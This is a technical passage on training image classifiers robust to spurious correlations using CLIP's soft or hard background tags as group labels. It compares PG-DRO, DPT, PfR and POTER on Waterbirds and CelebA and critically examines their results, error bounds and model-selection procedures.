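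The effect on a single image is easiest to see from its weight in a training step. If the two waterbird groups currently have the weights $q_{\text{land}}$ and $q_{\text{water}}$, a waterbird with land probability $p$ counts in proportion to

$$p\,\frac{q_{\text{land}}}{\tilde n_{\text{land}}}+(1-p)\,\frac{q_{\text{water}}}{\tilde n_{\text{water}}}$$

With equal group weights and soft sizes of 56 for waterbirds on land and 1,057 for waterbirds on water, a waterbird that is certainly on land counts 19 times as much as one that is certainly on water. A waterbird with a 50% probability of being on land counts about 10 times as much, and one with a 10% probability counts almost three times as much.

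### An example with three images

Take three waterbirds with land probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2. The soft loss of the land group is

$$\frac{0.9\cdot 2.0+0.5\cdot 1.0+0.1\cdot 0.2}{0.9+0.5+0.1}=\frac{2.32}{1.5}\approx 1.55$$

With hard tags, the result depends on where the middle image falls. The table shows each image's share of the land group.

| Probability of land | Loss | Soft tags | Hard tags, middle image on land | Hard tags, middle image on water |
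|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss of the land group | | 1.55 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

If the middle probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the hard loss rises from 1.5 to 2.0, while the soft loss changes by less than 0.01. Soft tags therefore make training less sensitive to small changes in the prompts or the cut-off. However, the third image still has a small influence on the land group, even though it almost certainly shows water.

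### Hard and soft tags compared

Ghosal and Li compared hard and soft tags from CLIP and four taggers trained on labeled validation images. They trained a ResNet-50 with group DRO on the hard tags and with PG-DRO on the soft tags. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Tagger | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no labels | 87.6 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
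| Supervised, all validation labels | 88.0 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Supervised, 5% of labels | 87.5 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Semi-supervised, all labels | 89.0 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Semi-supervised, 5% of labels | 87.1 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 87.8 |

Group DRO with true labels reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. Switching from hard to soft CLIP tags therefore closed more than half of the gap to these results on Waterbirds and all of it on CelebA.

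Over three runs, the standard deviation for the soft CLIP tags was 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA, compared with 0.9 and 1.5 for true labels. Ghosal and Li don't report a standard deviation for the hard CLIP tags. If it was about 0.8 on Waterbirds, the 1.8-point gain from soft tags is about three standard errors if the hard-tag figure is also an average of three runs, and about two if it comes from one run. The gain on CelebA is about one standard error and amounts to roughly two of the 180 blond men in the test set, so it could easily be chance.

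The pattern across taggers is better evidence, since soft tags did better in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other, but not all of the comparisons were fair. The hard-tag figures for the semi-supervised tagger come from Nam and colleagues' paper, so the training set-up may differ. For the supervised tagger with 5% of the labels, the hard-tag figures are identical on both datasets, at 92.5% on average and 87.5% in the worst group, which may be a copying error. Ghosal and Li also describe a search over learning rates, weight penalties and values of $C$ for PG-DRO only. Since changing $C$ alone made a difference of 5.1 points, less careful tuning of the hard-tag runs could explain a gain of two points. Soft CLIP tags probably help a little on Waterbirds, but the evidence for CelebA is weak.

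Ghosal and Li also write that PG-DRO works better with CLIP's tags than with those from a tagger trained on 5% of the validation labels, on both datasets. But in their results, CLIP's tags do better by 0.2 points on Waterbirds and worse by 0.6 on CelebA.

PG-DRO made its largest gain on CivilComments, a text task. With taggers trained on the labeled validation data, it reached 73.6% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 69.1% for group DRO on true labels. On MultiNLI, the figures were 78.9% and 77.5%.

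### The synthetic experiment

To explain why soft tags help, Ghosal and Li built a dataset of 4,000 points with two coordinates. The class $y$ and the attribute $e$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and they agree for 95% of the points, which leaves 100 points in each minority group. The coordinates are

$$z_{\text{inv}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\,0.5),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(e,\,0.05)$$

where the second number is the variance. A classifier that used only $z_{\text{inv}}$ would be right about 92% of the time in every group. One that used only $z_e$ would be right on almost all majority points and wrong on almost all minority points, but its average accuracy would be 95%, so ordinary training favors $z_e$.

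Ghosal and Li trained a small network to predict the attribute from 100 group-labeled points, then trained one classifier using its hard tags and another using its probabilities as soft tags. The network was unsure about some of the minority points, and hard tagging put some of these in the wrong group. The classifier trained with soft tags relied more on $z_{\text{inv}}$ and had higher worst-group accuracy.

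The attribute in this dataset is unambiguous, however. Its two values lie almost nine standard deviations apart along $z_e$, so a threshold at zero would tag practically every point correctly. The tagger was unsure because it had seen too few examples. If its 100 points had the same proportions as the full dataset, only about five came from the minority groups, and it could easily have learned to predict the attribute partly from the class. The experiment shows that soft tags can make up for a poorly trained tagger. It doesn't test the case that motivates Ghosal and Li's method, a bird with both land and water behind it.

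### Mixed images and unsure taggers

A probability of 50% can reflect a mixed image or the tagger's uncertainty. A photograph may show a lake and its wooded shore in equal parts, so that even a person couldn't pick one background. The classifier's result on such an image gives some information about how it handles both backgrounds. Another photograph may show only forest but be too dark for CLIP to recognize it, even though the image belongs to one group that a person could identify.

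The softmax doesn't distinguish these cases, because similarities of 0.27 to both prompts give the same output as similarities of 0.19. The higher pair might indicate a mixed image, but similarity also depends on the wording of the prompts. Looking at a few dozen images near the cut-off is more reliable. If most are mixed, soft tags describe them well. If a person can easily identify the background, labeling those images by hand should help more than using soft weights.

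Probabilities are unnecessary when an example is known to belong to several groups. *STaR-DRO* (2026), a training method for language models, uses texts with several annotations each. It can count a text toward the group of every annotation, with a correction for the overlap. It can also apply each group's weight only to the words that belong to the relevant annotation.

### How soft weights fail

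Soft tags recover little when the tagger is confidently wrong. Hard CLIP tags missed nine of the 56 waterbirds on land. If CLIP gave each of these nine a 40% probability of land, soft tags would return the equivalent of 3.6 images to the group. If it gave them 2%, soft tags would return only 0.2, and PG-DRO would do no better than group DRO. These two cases can't be distinguished from the tags' average accuracy.

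A temperature that is too high causes the opposite problem by pushing every probability toward 50%. If every waterbird has a 50% probability of a land background, both waterbird groups have the same loss, which is the average over all waterbirds. PG-DRO can then balance only the two classes, and the background no longer affects the objective.

Even a moderate temperature can do harm, because waterbirds on water far outnumber waterbirds on land. Suppose the margin is −0.02 for all 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for all 1,057 on water. Hard tags would all be correct, but with soft tags, most of the land group's weight would come from pictures of water.

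| Temperature | Land probability, land images | Land probability, water images | Soft size of the land group | Share that is really land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 551 | 5% |
| 1/30 | 64.6% | 35.4% | 411 | 9% |
| 1/100 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 175 | 28% |
| 1/200 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 74 | 74% |
| Hard tags | 100% | 0% | 56 | 100% |

At CLIP's own temperature of 1/100, almost three quarters of the land group's weight would come from water images, even though CLIP mistagged none of them. Real margins vary more than this, and a temperature and class offset fitted on labeled images would correct the error. But anyone who uses CLIP's default probabilities in PG-DRO should first compare the soft group sizes with a rough estimate of the true sizes.

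Changing the tagger can bring the problem back. *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of how well image-text models recognize everyday postures, found flatter scores for SigLIP than for two models trained like CLIP. CLIP is trained by comparing captions for each image, while SigLIP is trained by scoring each image-caption pair separately. Fitting a single temperature also improved calibration less for SigLIP than for the other two models.

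Calibrated probabilities can still give the wrong group losses. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, studied the same kind of weighted average in lending. Some US lenders have to show that they don't discriminate by race but may not ask applicants for their race, so analysts estimate it from information such as the address. For large samples, the weighted average for group $u$ differs from the true one by

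$$-\frac{\mathbb E\left[\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbb 1[A=u],\,Y\mid Z)\right]}{P(A=u)}$$

where $A$ is the true group, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ the information behind the probability. To apply this to one class in PG-DRO, let $A$ be the background, $Y$ the classifier's loss and $Z$ the margin. The error is zero if images with the same margin have the same average loss on both backgrounds. That condition fails when the classifier relies on the background in ways the margin doesn't capture.

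Suppose the tagger gives some waterbirds a 50% probability of being on land. Half of them are on land, with a loss of 2.0, and half are on water, with a loss of 0.2. They count toward both groups with an average loss of 1.1. PG-DRO therefore underestimates the loss on land and overestimates the loss on water, so it shifts less weight to the waterbirds on land. The error would disappear if the tagger's probability took into account everything in the image that affects the loss, but a single similarity margin can't do that.

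Hard tags also produce errors, which can go in the opposite direction. In an example by Chen and colleagues, 70 of 100 applicants in a rich neighborhood belong to group a, compared with 30 of 100 in a poor one. The bank approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates between the groups is 40 percentage points. Assigning everyone in each neighborhood to its larger group gives a gap of 100 points, while the weighted averages give exactly 40. In about 17 million real mortgage applications, however, hard assignment overstated the racial gaps and weighted averages understated them.

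*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) guards against wrong group probabilities by requiring a fairness condition to hold for every soft group assignment in a permitted set. If the set is right, any solution also satisfies the condition for the true groups, a guarantee that PG-DRO lacks. The optimization is harder, though, because the permitted set changes with the model. The paper also predates Ghosal and Li's claim to be, to their knowledge, the first to use group probabilities instead of hard membership.

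### Later methods with soft weights

Later work has rarely used CLIP's probabilities as group weights, and the other text-based methods described above train on hard groups. Recent soft-weight methods mostly get their weights from labeled examples or learn them during training.

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, train the tagger and the classifier together. The lower level of their method, Bi-PG-DRO, trains the classifier's last layer on soft groups. The upper level adjusts the tagger and the rest of the network to reduce the worst-group loss on a small group-labeled validation set. A penalty keeps the overall group proportions close to those in the labeled sample, but the tagger doesn't have to predict the attribute accurately. Replacing this penalty with a loss for accurate prediction gave the same worst-group accuracy on one dataset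 and slightly lower accuracy on two.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on data in which the minority group changes between training and testing. In CelebA, for example, the blond men wear glasses only in the test set. In a dataset of colored digits, the minority digits are rotated by 90 degrees in the validation and test sets. In CivilComments, all the toxic test comments that mention Black people also mention white people. The hard-tag method in the table is SSA, by Nam and colleagues. The figures are worst-group accuracies with standard deviations over three runs.

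| Method | Colored digits | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.6 ± 1.7 | 25.0 ± 2.6 | 36.8 ± 4.6 |
| SSA, hard tags | 70.0 ± 2.9 | 58.6 ± 2.3 | 27.4 ± 8.6 |
| PG-DRO, soft tags | 64.3 ± 2.0 | 66.7 ± 1.0 | 16.1 ± 3.1 |
| Bi-PG-DRO, learned soft tags | 71.7 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 3.4 | 68.2 ± 0.2 |

PG-DRO beat SSA on CelebA but lost on the other two datasets, and both did worse than ERM on CivilComments. SSA and PG-DRO train their taggers differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hard versus soft tags. Still, it makes the near-unanimous results of Ghosal and Li look less general. Bi-PG-DRO has a large lead, but it trains most of the network directly on the validation loss, so its lead doesn't show whether soft tags are better either. On the digits, the validation set already contains the rotated images.

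Learned soft groups can also perform poorly. AGRO (2023) trains its tagger adversarially to find soft groups with high loss. In the same tests it reached only 22.8%, 22.1% and 24.5%, below ERM on CelebA and CivilComments. Outside image classification, *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) uses sensitive attributes to help find hidden subgroups with a mixture model and combines this with robust optimization.

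POTER, the method proposed in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, comes closer to a similarity-based weight. It compares training images with labeled reference images instead of prompts. For Waterbirds, the reference set consists of validation images from the two minority groups. Within each class, POTER computes the cheapest way to move the training images' total weight onto the reference images, where the cost is the squared distance between image vectors. The solution includes a number $f_i$ for each training image, which measures how much the cost would rise if that image had more weight. Images that resemble the reference set have low values, and their weights are

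$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on fewer images. POTER then trains once with the weighted loss and needs no group DRO.

Waterbirds on land had an average weight of 10.19 and waterbirds on water 1.87, where 1 is the average across all training images. Weights also varied widely within groups. For waterbirds on land, the middle half ranged from 0.91 to 16.07, so about a quarter had below-average weights. A waterbird on water with some land in view got more weight than one on open water, as a mixed image should under a soft method.

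By these averages, waterbirds on land had about 22% of their class's total weight, compared with 50% under group-balanced reweighting. POTER still reached 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, while group DRO with true labels reached 90.6% and 89.3% in the same comparison. Choosing the right images within a group may therefore matter as much as giving the group a large total weight.

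POTER has a much clearer advantage when class labels are wrong. With 30% of the training labels flipped, it reached 85.3% on Waterbirds, while group DRO with true group labels fell to 52.2%. Like group DRO, PG-DRO shifts weight according to the loss, which wrong class labels inflate, so soft tags alone probably wouldn't protect it. However, POTER needs group-labeled reference images. Images that CLIP confidently tags as minority examples could replace them, but this appears to be untested.

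## What tagging errors cost in training and model selection

Most comparisons between tags and true labels also differ in the training set-up, so they don't isolate the effect of wrong tags. Jiang and colleagues changed only the source of the attribute labels. They trained DPT, their prompt-tuning method, on CLIP ViT-L/14 with the same weighting formula and settings each time. The table gives the classifier's worst-group accuracy in percent, with the tagger's worst-group accuracy in parentheses. The last row is CoOp, which trains the same kind of prompt without groups.

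| Source of attribute labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 87.1 | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| CLIP text prompts | 86.5 (72.0) | 88.4 (97.1) | 93.8 (85.3) |
| ERM confidence | 63.2 (16.1) | 55.6 (16.5) | 91.6 (40.3) |
| k-means | 47.8 (17.9) | 83.9 (62.4) | 92.3 (13.3) |
| None (CoOp) | 58.4 | 23.9 | 90.8 |

CLIP's tags did about as well as true labels. The 0.6-point gap on Waterbirds is about four birds in a test group of 642. MetaShift isn't a useful test of tag quality, because CoOp already reaches 90.8% on it. CLIP's tags beat true labels there by 1.5 points, which would be one of the 65 outdoor cats that Zhu and colleagues count in the test set.

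On the other two datasets, the source of the tags matters a lot. On Waterbirds, tags from clusters gave a result 11 points worse than using no groups. On CelebA, they improved the result by 60 points, compared with 64 for true labels, even though their worst-group tagging accuracy was only 62.4%.

### Why a 72% tagger can cost so little

Training never uses the names of the groups. If a tagger called every land background "water" and every water background "land", its accuracy would be zero, but the groups would contain the same images as with correct tags. The tags' usefulness depends on how differently the tagger treats the two backgrounds within a class. If it tags waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water as "land" equally often, the tags are useless, whatever their accuracy.

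Reweighting also sets the total weight of a group, so when the tagger misses some waterbirds on land, the ones it finds each get more weight. Wrongly added images do more damage because they take part of the group's weight. The table shows the effect for the CLIP tags of Ghosal and Li, which put 47 of the 56 waterbirds on land in the right group and wrongly added 18 waterbirds on water to it. The DPT rows use $\eta=5$ and assume, as in the earlier example, that the classifier gives the correct class an average probability of 0.6 on land and 0.9 on water.

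| Weighting | Share of the class's weight on waterbirds that are really on land |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Equal group weights, CLIP tags | 37% |
| Equal group weights, true labels | 50% |
| DPT, CLIP tags | 54% |
| DPT, true labels | 82% |

Even with these errors, the waterbirds on land get at least seven times their original share. A method that also weights by error can partly compensate for the wrongly added images, although they make the group look easier than it is.

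This argument works only if CLIP wrongly puts few images in the minority groups. The 72.0% that Jiang and colleagues report could mean that CLIP found 462 of the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set. At that rate it would miss about 16 of the 56 in the training set, and the calculation above would change little. If 72.0% is instead CLIP's accuracy on one of the large training groups, at least 84% of the images in a tagged minority group would be there by mistake. Equal group weights would then give the real minority images about 8% of their class's weight, hardly more than the original 5%. That is hard to reconcile with a worst-group accuracy of 86.5%, so CLIP's errors in this experiment were probably mostly minority images it failed to find.

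There are two other possible explanations. Some wrong tags may belong to ambiguous pictures, such as a forest with a pond, where the true label is a poor indicator of the features a classifier detects. And DPT trains only about 3,000 parameters on Waterbirds, so it can't memorize individual images that carry too much weight. Jiang and colleagues tested neither explanation. Repeating the swap while training a whole network would test the second. In the closest result, Ghosal and Li trained a ResNet-50 with group DRO and lost 3.1 points on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA by using hard CLIP tags, though they may have tuned the two versions differently.

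### A bound that adds the tagging error

Setlur and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee for PfR, their method of running group DRO on tags. Their Theorem 5.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the worst-group error of the trained classifier $\hat f$ satisfies

$$\text{err}_{\text{wg}}(\hat f)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\log\left(C(\mathcal F)\,K/\delta\right)}{n}}\;+\;\text{err}_{\text{tag}}$$

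Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of classifiers that training can choose from, $C(\mathcal F)$ measures how large that set is, $K$ is the number of groups, and $n$ is the number of training images. The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. The square root is the error from limited data, which group DRO with true labels also has. The last term, $\text{err}_{\text{tag}}$, is the share of all images with a wrong tag. If the theorem were right, an average tagging error of 3% would add only about three points to the worst-group error.

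The proof compares each true group $g$ with the corresponding tagged group $\hat g$. With a misprint corrected, the central inequality is

$$\mathbb E[\ell\mid g]\;\le\;\mathbb E[\ell\mid g\cap\hat g]\;+\;P(\text{not in }\hat g\mid g)\;+\;P(\text{not in }g\mid\hat g)$$

for a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1. The second term on the right is the share of the group's images that the tagger misses. The third is the contamination of the tagged group. The proof then replaces both with the average tagging error. Ghosal and Li's tags show how much this changes.

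| | Missed | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 16% | 28% |
| Landbirds on water | 11% | 37% |
| Value used in the proof | 3% in total | |

Average tagging error can't replace per-group error, because an average over all images barely reflects errors on a group that makes up 1.2% of them. A tagger that calls every waterbird's background "water" and every landbird's background "land" is wrong on 240 of the 4,795 training images, an average error of 5%, but those 240 are all the minority-group images. This leaves two of the four tagged groups empty, so group DRO can only balance the classes.

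Suppose training can choose between two classifiers. One uses the bird and is wrong 8% of the time in every group. The other uses only the background and is wrong on 5% of each class. Group DRO on these tags picks the second, whose error in both minority groups is 100%. With unlimited data in the same proportions, the theorem gives a bound of about 5%, or 10% after adding the training error, which appears in the proof but not the theorem. Multiplying the bound by a constant can't fix this, because the average tagging error shrinks as the minority groups get rarer, while the worst-group error stays at 100%.

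The square-root term has a similar problem because it uses the size of the whole training set, 4,795 images, but the loss on waterbirds on land is an average over 56 images. Replacing 4,795 with 56 makes the term about nine times as large.

A valid bound would keep the two within-group terms. For waterbirds on land, they add up to 44 percentage points, while the actual loss in Ghosal and Li's results was 3.1 points. The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst case on every mistagged image. The actual loss is close to the average tagging error of 3.0%, but the results of Setlur and colleagues don't suggest that the two generally match. Of their four benchmarks, CelebA had the lowest average tagging error, 0.9%, and the largest loss compared with true labels, 2.7 points. On MultiNLI, the tagging error was 3.8% and the loss was only 0.3 points.

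### Random and systematic errors

Zhu and colleagues deliberately corrupted group labels by assigning each image in a random subset of the training data to a random group within its class, then trained PPA on the result. Worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as the subset contained fewer than 10% of the training images. The original group labels came from a biased classifier, not from text prompts, so they already contained errors.

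With two groups per class, about half of the images picked for random relabeling keep their original group, so 10% noise changes only about 5% of the labels. Applied to the true groups of Waterbirds, this noise would still move 53 waterbirds on water into the much smaller group of waterbirds on land, and move three images out of it. Half of the images in the land group would then be wrong, compared with 28% for CLIP's tags. But the group would lose only 5% of its true members, while CLIP missed 16%.

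Tests with random errors may also understate the harm from CLIP's misses, because random errors fall on typical images. CLIP mistook land for water far more often behind waterbirds than behind landbirds, so the missed waterbirds on land may have something in common, such as a swimming posture. The images left after random misses still represent the group, but systematic misses may remove a whole kind of image from the group that gets extra weight, and the classifier can go on failing on that kind.

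When images are wrongly added to a group, CLIP's systematic errors may do less harm than random ones. A water picture that CLIP mistags as land may show a wooded shore, and extra weight on it probably does less harm than extra weight on a picture of open sea. A fair test would add random errors to each true group at CLIP's error rate for that group, then compare a classifier trained on those labels with one trained on CLIP's tags. If the classifier trained on CLIP's tags did worse, the systematic part of the errors would be the cause.

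Research on wrong class labels gives some idea of how much it matters where errors occur. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipping 10% of class labels lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 72.9% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 66.9% on CelebA. Flipping 20% lowered it to 54.3% and 59.5%, respectively.

These losses are much larger than those from CLIP's tags, but they don't measure the effect of wrong tags, because they come from wrong class labels, which are a more serious error. If a landbird on land is labeled "waterbird", the classifier trains on the wrong class, which doesn't happen when only the tag is wrong. The image also joins the waterbirds on land if the groups follow the noisy labels. At 10% noise, about 350 such images would join some 50 correctly labeled ones.

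The same paper compares noise spread over all groups with noise confined to the minority groups. One method it tests, KNN-RAD, corrects class labels using similar images and then retrains the last layer. With 30% of all Waterbirds labels flipped (about 1,440 images), KNN-RAD reached 68.9% accuracy in the worst group. With 60% flipped in only the two minority groups (144 images, or 3% of the training set), it reached 7.5%. CLIP mistagged about 144 images too.

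### Which groups choose the model

Tags can also affect which model the user selects. Researchers usually choose the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so that data needs group labels too. These settings can matter more than the tags. On Waterbirds, Ghosal and Li gained 5.1 points from the group-size adjustment alone, and Zhu and colleagues gained 1.6 points by tuning how strongly PPA's loss corrects for group size.

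Li, Liu and Hu (2023) propose BAM, a method that first exaggerates a model's bias. They distinguish between having group labels on a small validation set and having none at all. Papers on text-based tags are often unclear about which case applies.

| Method | Rule for choosing the model | Source of validation groups | Where the paper claims to need no true group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | not explained | tags | training and validation |
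| PG-DRO with CLIP | best worst-group validation accuracy | not stated | apparently both |
| DRO-B2T | best worst-group validation accuracy | not stated | training |
| PfR | not explained | not stated, except on chest X-rays | not specified by data split |

DPT is the clearest case. Jiang and colleagues list it as using no group annotations in either the training or validation set, and when they swapped the source of the group labels, the groups changed in both sets. The 0.6-point loss on Waterbirds therefore includes any harm from using the tags to select the model. But they don't explain how they used the validation groups or chose $\eta$ for each dataset.

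Ghosal and Li list the CLIP version of PG-DRO as using group labels from "None" of the data. The same column has "train & val. set" for group DRO, so it includes validation labels, and "None" should mean that the validation groups also came from tagging. But they describe tagging only the training images, and they report selecting image models by worst-group validation accuracy, from up to 54 combinations of settings. If they used true validation groups for that selection, the CLIP version did use group labels.

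Kim and colleagues use a check mark in their results for methods that used true group labels "for training", so the missing mark for DRO-B2T does not show whether it used them for validation. On Waterbirds, they chose among eight settings and up to 300 epochs, or as many as 2,400 candidate models. Some of the comparison methods, including Just Train Twice, used true validation groups, so DRO-B2T would not have had an unfair advantage over those methods if it did the same. But a user without true group labels could not then repeat the procedure.

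Setlur and colleagues assume in general that they have no group annotations, but they don't describe how they chose PfR's settings. No public drain labels existed for their chest X-rays, even for validation, so any groups they used with those images must have come from tags.

### How wrong tags distort a validation score

The measured accuracy of a tagged group mixes two kinds of image. If $c$ is the contamination, $A_{\text{in}}$ the classifier's accuracy on the images that belong in the group and $A_{\text{out}}$ its accuracy on those that don't, then

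$$A_{\text{tagged}}=(1-c)\,A_{\text{in}}+c\,A_{\text{out}}$$

A model that relies on the background does well on waterbirds on water, so its score for waterbirds on land rises when images of waterbirds on water are wrongly tagged as land. The table compares two invented models that both do well on landbirds. It uses the error rates of Ghosal and Li's tags and assumes that the tagged images are otherwise typical of their true groups.

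| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, waterbirds on land | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| True accuracy, waterbirds on water | 98.0 | 78.0 |
| Tagged land group, balanced validation set (2% contamination) | 70.6 | 76.0 |
| Tagged land group, training proportions (28% contamination) | 77.8 | 76.6 |

Model B's worst-group accuracy is six points higher than model A's. Selecting by the tagged groups correctly picks model B when the validation set is balanced, but picks model A when the validation set has the training set's proportions. The standard Waterbirds validation set is balanced within each class, so experiments on it don't reveal this problem. A validation set held out from a user's own training data will have the skewed proportions.

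CelebA is a harder test because its validation set is about as skewed as its training set, so mistagged women could again make up about a third of the blond people tagged as men. DPT still did as well with tags as with true labels. This suggests that tags can be good enough for choosing a model even on skewed data, though DPT used fixed settings, which may have left few choices for tagging errors to affect.

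Missed images can also distort the score. If CLIP misses the waterbirds on land that look most like they are on water, those images are probably easy for a classifier that relies on the background. The tagged group would then contain mostly the harder images, and the score would be too low. This could partly offset the effect of contamination, but none of the four papers measures it.

### What a small hand-labeled set buys

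Just Train Twice uses group labels only to choose its settings, so its results show how many labels that choice requires. Ghosal and Li quote its worst-group accuracy with different fractions of the validation group labels.

| Share of validation labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| 10% | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| 5% | 76.0 | 82.2 |

About 120 labeled images were enough on Waterbirds, but 60 were not. A random 60 would include only about seven waterbirds on land, so one more mistake would lower that group's measured accuracy by 14 points. On CelebA, a 5% sample has nearly 1,000 images but only about nine blond men. The small sample did no harm, which may have been luck. PG-DRO, which also uses the labels to train its tagger, lost accuracy more gradually on Waterbirds and still reached 90.3% with a tenth of the labels.

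Collecting such a set takes fewer checks with tags. At the error rates of Ghosal and Li's tags, finding 100 waterbirds on land would take 138 checks among waterbirds tagged "land", compared with about 2,000 among waterbirds picked at random. The set would still lack the kinds of image that CLIP misses, so it should also include some waterbirds on land found in a random sample of those tagged "water".

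A hundred images are enough to reject a model that fails on most of the group, but not to tell two similar models apart. If models A and B made their mistakes independently, a sample of 100 waterbirds on land would rank them in the wrong order about 17% of the time. With 400 images, which would take about 550 checks to collect, the chance of a wrong ranking would fall to 3%.
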